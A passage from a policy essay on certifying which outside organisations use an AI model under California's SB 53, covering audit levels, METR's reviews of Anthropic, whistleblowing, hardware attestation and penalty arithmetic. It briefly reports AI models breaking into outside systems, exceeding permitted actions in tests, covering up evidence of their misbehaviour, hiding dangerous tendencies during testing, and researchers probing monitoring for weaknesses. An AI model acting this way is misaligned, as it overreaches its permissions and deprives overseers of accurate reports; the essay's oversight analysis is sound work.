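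This assumes that executives who have something to disclose but are unaware of it are more likely than others to admit that they don't know. That is plausible, since poor records make hidden deployments more likely. But if only a quarter of them admitted it, the same share as among other executives, 14.0% of the unqualified certificates would be false, very slightly more than before.

Lawyers could also start recommending "not known" as the default answer, so the signer should have to explain why she doesn't know and when she will, or why she never can. She may never be able to know what is deployed on a classified network. But "never" would be hard to defend for the company's own permissions register, and a regulator could reasonably stop accepting "not known" there after the first year. If "not known" carried as heavy a penalty as a false certificate, however, executives would go back to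 guessing.

### Will able people refuse the job?

The judge in *Caremark* worried that stricter liability would deter good people from serving on company boards. It could also deter people from taking executive jobs that require them to sign for AI deployments. A talented engineer might turn down a post as head of safety if one mistake by a cloud partner could ruin her.

It is somewhat reassuring that American public companies have found two officers to sign every quarterly report since 2002, despite the threat of prison. But this record doesn't show who turned the jobs down, or whether the people who took them were as good. It also may not apply to a law that the authorities enforced more often.

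The inventory version is less demanding than it may seem, because an executive who reads the statements, discloses the gaps and corrects errors promptly can be wrong about the hospital software maker without having lied. If the law excuses sincere and reasonable mistakes, as SB 53 does, her personal risk comes mainly from things she controls. She faces more risk if she signs an unqualified statement that "no outside use exists" under a rule that punishes every error, and a sensible candidate might well refuse to sign it.

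Some refusals to sign would also be useful, because a head of safety who examines the records and then refuses tells the board something that a more compliant colleague would have left out.

### Will anyone still read it after the tenth time?

The Netherlands requires everyone who works in finance to take an oath. For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent trained testers to ask 201 Dutch financial advisers a question that set the bank's interests against the customer's. A 2021 presentation of the study, under the same title, reports that without a reminder of the oath, nearly half of the advice was not in the customer's interest. When testers mentioned the oath directly, advisers were less likely to put the bank first, although the effect was weaker than Dutch regulators had predicted. So an oath can still have some influence long after people take it,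 but mostly when someone reminds them of it.

Financial executives don't seem to pay much attention to compulsory ethics codes either. Research described by Newswise found that legal requirements to adopt such codes influenced executives' strategic decisions less than pressure from people with an economic stake in the company. It also distinguished companies that use their codes from those that have them for show. A deployment certificate may matter more if a customer or an insurer relies on it than if it is simply filed with the government.

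Wording can make a certificate harder to sign out of habit. In the trial by Zickfeld and colleagues, people who had to retype the most effective oath improved by 12.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for those who only ticked a box. Retyping made little difference on average across all oaths, so it may help only when the words are specific. Timing also had a small effect. People reported 87.4% of their income if they took an oath just before reporting it, and 85.0% if they took it before the sorting task.

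Retyping a legal paragraph every quarter would soon become routine. It would probably be more useful to show the chief executive last quarter's list beside the new one and have her write a sentence about each important change. If a hospital software maker is still listed after its contract has ended, she would have to explain why.

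## What can check an attestation without trusting the signer?

A chief executive can attach a list of every outside user on record to her certificate and still be wrong. If an engineer gave the hospital software maker a copy of Model X, the withdrawn model in the earlier example, without recording it, the copy won't be on her list. To find it, somebody has to look at evidence she didn't choose. Auditors, employees, computer hardware and regulators can supply some of that evidence, but each would miss some deployments.

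### Outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At the lowest, auditors mostly take the company's word, and at the highest they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | What the auditors get | What they can still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
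| 1 (limited) | Weeks or a few months with one system, plus written statements from the company | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Pilots already done |
| 2 (moderate) | Months, with samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | Anything outside the samples, undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
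| 3 (high) | Years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident logs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

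An auditor testing the developer's newest model at level 1 would not find Model X. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". The auditor's finding about the newest model is correct, but it doesn't cover preview versions the developer may have with partners, or weights that may be in a customer's own data centre. At level 2, the auditor would find the hospital software maker only if the sample happened to include old permissions. At level 3, every deployment is in scope, so the auditor should find a forgotten permission but might still miss a copy that left no record.

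The lower levels are better at detecting mistakes than fraud, so they suit cases where an executive signs a false certificate without realizing it's false. In those cases nobody is hiding anything from the auditor, and an engineer may tell her in an interview what he never told the chief executive. But if the developer doesn't know about a deployment, it can't include it in the list the auditor samples from.

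Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or promote auditing, so they have an interest in more auditing. They also describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, a level 2 audit costs about as much as SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, a small amount for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

### The White House accord

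At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point agreement with President Trump on internal controls and independent assessment. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

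Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team, and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026. (Stan lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company.) By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

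A company could therefore keep its promise on auditors by signing a contract for a level 1 review on December 31. The auditor might also arrive a month before the company has standards to audit against. The board meeting could matter more than it seems, because an auditor's warning would put the directors on notice. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring licensed verifiers at the largest developers, but Congress hasn't passed it.

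Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a good objection to auditing a claim that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to auditing a list of who can use Model X, since the auditor needs only the list and the records behind it.

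### METR at Anthropic

When Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had broken into outside systems, the company was already discussing an independent review with METR. The plan was for METR to see all the transcripts and run the relevant models itself. The two had signed an agreement by 9 September, but METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December.

The review was useful before METR had reported anything. Preparing records for it led staff to the fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But the arrangement has a weakness, because if METR had received only the transcripts from Anthropic's first search, "all the transcripts" would have left out that incident.

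METR's other work for the company shows how much an outside check depends on access. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it asked for no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

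The access then became much deeper. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

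This let METR compare a public statement with the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was probably an honest best estimate, but readers couldn't see how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

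Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust and from whom.

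Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong ties to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. But it worked unpaid on the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, has raised commitments of about $71 million, and published a conclusion less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement just when METR was about to find a problem, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

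METR also tests the kind of internal monitoring that executives rely on when they certify that nothing went wrong inside the company. Its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI.

### Employees who speak up

Employees see much more than six visitors can. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The gap was wider in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of fraud investigators. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees, while external auditors exposed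 3%. That survey covers many small thefts, which auditors aren't mainly looking for.

Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result of speaking up.

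SB 53 protects an AI developer's employees from retaliation only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can go to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The engineer who set up access for the hospital software maker may not be covered. He would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law.

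SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a reward. Even if it gave them up to 30% of the penalty, as the False Claims Act can, the most they could get for one violation would be $300,000, which is less than many AI engineers earn in a year. At a listed developer such as Anthropic, an employee could go to the SEC instead, which pays 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. But the false statement would have to break securities law, and a forgotten deployment at one hospital supplier probably wouldn't matter enough to investors for that.

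Employees can also provide evidence of what executives had been told. Duball notes that the New York Times, which had seen company emails, reported that OpenAI's leaders ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor working from samples might have missed those emails.

This check depends on somebody knowing about the problem and recognising it as one. The engineer may assume that the partnerships team approved the hospital software maker's access. If a reseller has passed the model on to its own customers, perhaps nobody at the developer knows about it.

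### What hardware can prove

Some AI chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't look into. An auditor can use one to confirm which model is running. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights and code, a short number that changes if any part of them changes. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the model she tested. Engineers call this "remote attestation".

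*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that the same method can make a safety test trustworthy to both sides. The chip runs only code that both have approved, so the auditor can get a genuine result without seeing the developer's weights, and the developer doesn't see the auditor's questions. But anyone who extracted the secret key could forge the signatures, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

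Fingerprints can also reveal changes to records. Suppose each entry in the developer's permissions register includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, and the company sends the latest fingerprint to a regulator every night. If someone later changes an old entry, the fingerprints after it will no longer match the ones the regulator holds.

That proves the record is unaltered, but it could still be false. If an engineer wrote "access to Model X cancelled" in September and then forgot to cancel it, the register will preserve the mistake. The regulator could catch this by comparing the register with the access logs, which show the hospital software maker still using the model.

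Proving that a record is complete is even harder, because an entry that nobody wrote leaves no gap in the chain. AI agents may add to this problem. METR warned in October that agents are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

Researchers hope to catch missing records by accounting for computing power. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has can add up the work in its logs and see how much chip time is unexplained. This is far too imprecise to detect a small deployment. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the hospital software maker's service occupies eight chips around the clock, it uses 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.08% of the total. Even if the developer accounted for 99% of its computing power, the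 unexplained 1% could hide 12 such deployments. The method suits the search for secret training runs, which use enormous amounts of computing power.

Chips in the developer's data centre can't provide evidence about a copy of Llama running on somebody else's computer, or about stolen weights. For a model on a classified network, the government would have to agree to share the evidence, and for one offered through a cloud service, the cloud company would have to agree. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one closely watched data centre, which rules out publishing them. Even a perfect fingerprint would show only which model ran, not whether the person using it was a nurse or a weapons designer.

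### Regulators with subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. A reader can do almost nothing to check the certificate that reads "To my knowledge, no organisation outside the company is using Model X", but a regulator with a subpoena can demand the permissions register for the certificate's date, the access logs, the bills and every internal message that mentions Model X. The register, logs and bills show whether any outside organisation was using the model. The messages show what the chief executive had heard, and the regulator can then ask her under oath about anything inconsistent with the certificate.

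The regulator doesn't have to depend on the developer for all of this. If the hospital software maker uses Model X through a cloud company, she can subpoena the cloud company as well and compare the two sets of records. A developer that had never asked its cloud partner for usage records would then learn about the deployment from the regulator.

Developers can resist subpoenas, as California accuses OpenAI of doing with the state's earlier one. A court can order a company to produce more, but that takes time, and the records may no longer exist. Destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison under another part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but a company that routinely deletes its logs after a week hasn't necessarily committed that crime.

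SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it helps a little by requiring them to keep the unredacted information for five years. METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports shows why this is useful, since the private version may contain doubts that show what the company's leaders really believed.

Opinions differ on how much checking SB 53 makes possible. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to manage their risks while letting government bodies verify what they claim. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that checking some of the claims the law calls for would take access to models' inner workings that independent verifiers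 don't normally have. A model that hides a dangerous tendency during testing produces the same results as a model without one. This problem, too, mostly affects claims about safety. Verifiers can check much of a claim about who is using a model against ordinary business records.

Governments can also test models themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute discovered in its own tests that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond what it was supposed to do in 9 of 43 runs. The institute didn't need anyone's attestation to learn this. But testing a model doesn't show a government where else it is running.

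These powers are useful only once a regulator knows what to ask about. She is unlikely to demand every message about Model X unless an auditor, an employee or an accident has given her a reason to.

### Bigger fines or better detection?

Since the work of the economist Gary Becker in the 1960s, scholars have often estimated deterrence by multiplying the size of a penalty by the chance of having to pay it. For a false attestation, that gives:

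Expected penalty = chance of discovery × chance of proving the required mental state × fine

The table starts from SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. The other starting figures are guesses. I assume a 5% chance that anyone discovers a false statement about a deployment, well below the share of corporate frauds that come to light (about a third), because a hidden deployment may have no victim.

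The 40% chance of proving the mental state applies only after someone has discovered the falsehood. The calculation also assumes a single violation, a company that cares only about the average cost, and no lawsuits or lost customers.

| Case | Discovery | Proof | Fine | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5% | 40% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Fine ten times larger | 5% | 40% | $10 million | $200,000 |
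| Discovery ten times likelier | 50% | 40% | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Discovery ten times likelier, and subpoenas double the chance of proof | 50% | 80% | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Certain discovery and proof | 100% | 100% | $1 million | $1 million |
| A fine of 3% of $10 billion in turnover, as in the EU | 5% | 40% | $300 million | $6 million |

Multiplying the fine by ten has the same effect as multiplying the chance of discovery by ten, but the chance of discovery can't go above 100%, while legislators can raise a fine as far as they like. With a $1 million maximum, a company that stands to gain $10 million from a false statement would come out ahead even if regulators caught it every time. At the starting odds, the fine would have to be $500 million to cancel that gain. With a 50% chance of discovery and an 80% chance of proof, $25 million would be enough.

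So for deterrence alone, larger fines can change the result more than better detection can. But better detection also uncovers false certificates from executives who didn't know they were wrong and so couldn't be deterred. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 120 of the 128 false certificates came from such executives. A 5% chance of discovery would expose about 6 of the 128, and a 50% chance would expose 64. A larger fine exposes none by itself, though it might persuade some companies to search harder before they sign.

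Whether it does depends on the mental state the law requires. Suppose the law punishes only executives who knew a statement was false, and one who arranges not to hear bad news cuts the chance of proving she knew from 40% to 5%. With a $1 million fine and a 5% chance of discovery, her ignorance saves the company $17,500 in expected penalties. Raising the fine to $10 million, or the chance of discovery to 50%, increases that saving to $175,000. Under a test like SB 53's, which excuses only statements that were reasonable as well as sincere, arranging not to know should save the company little or nothing.
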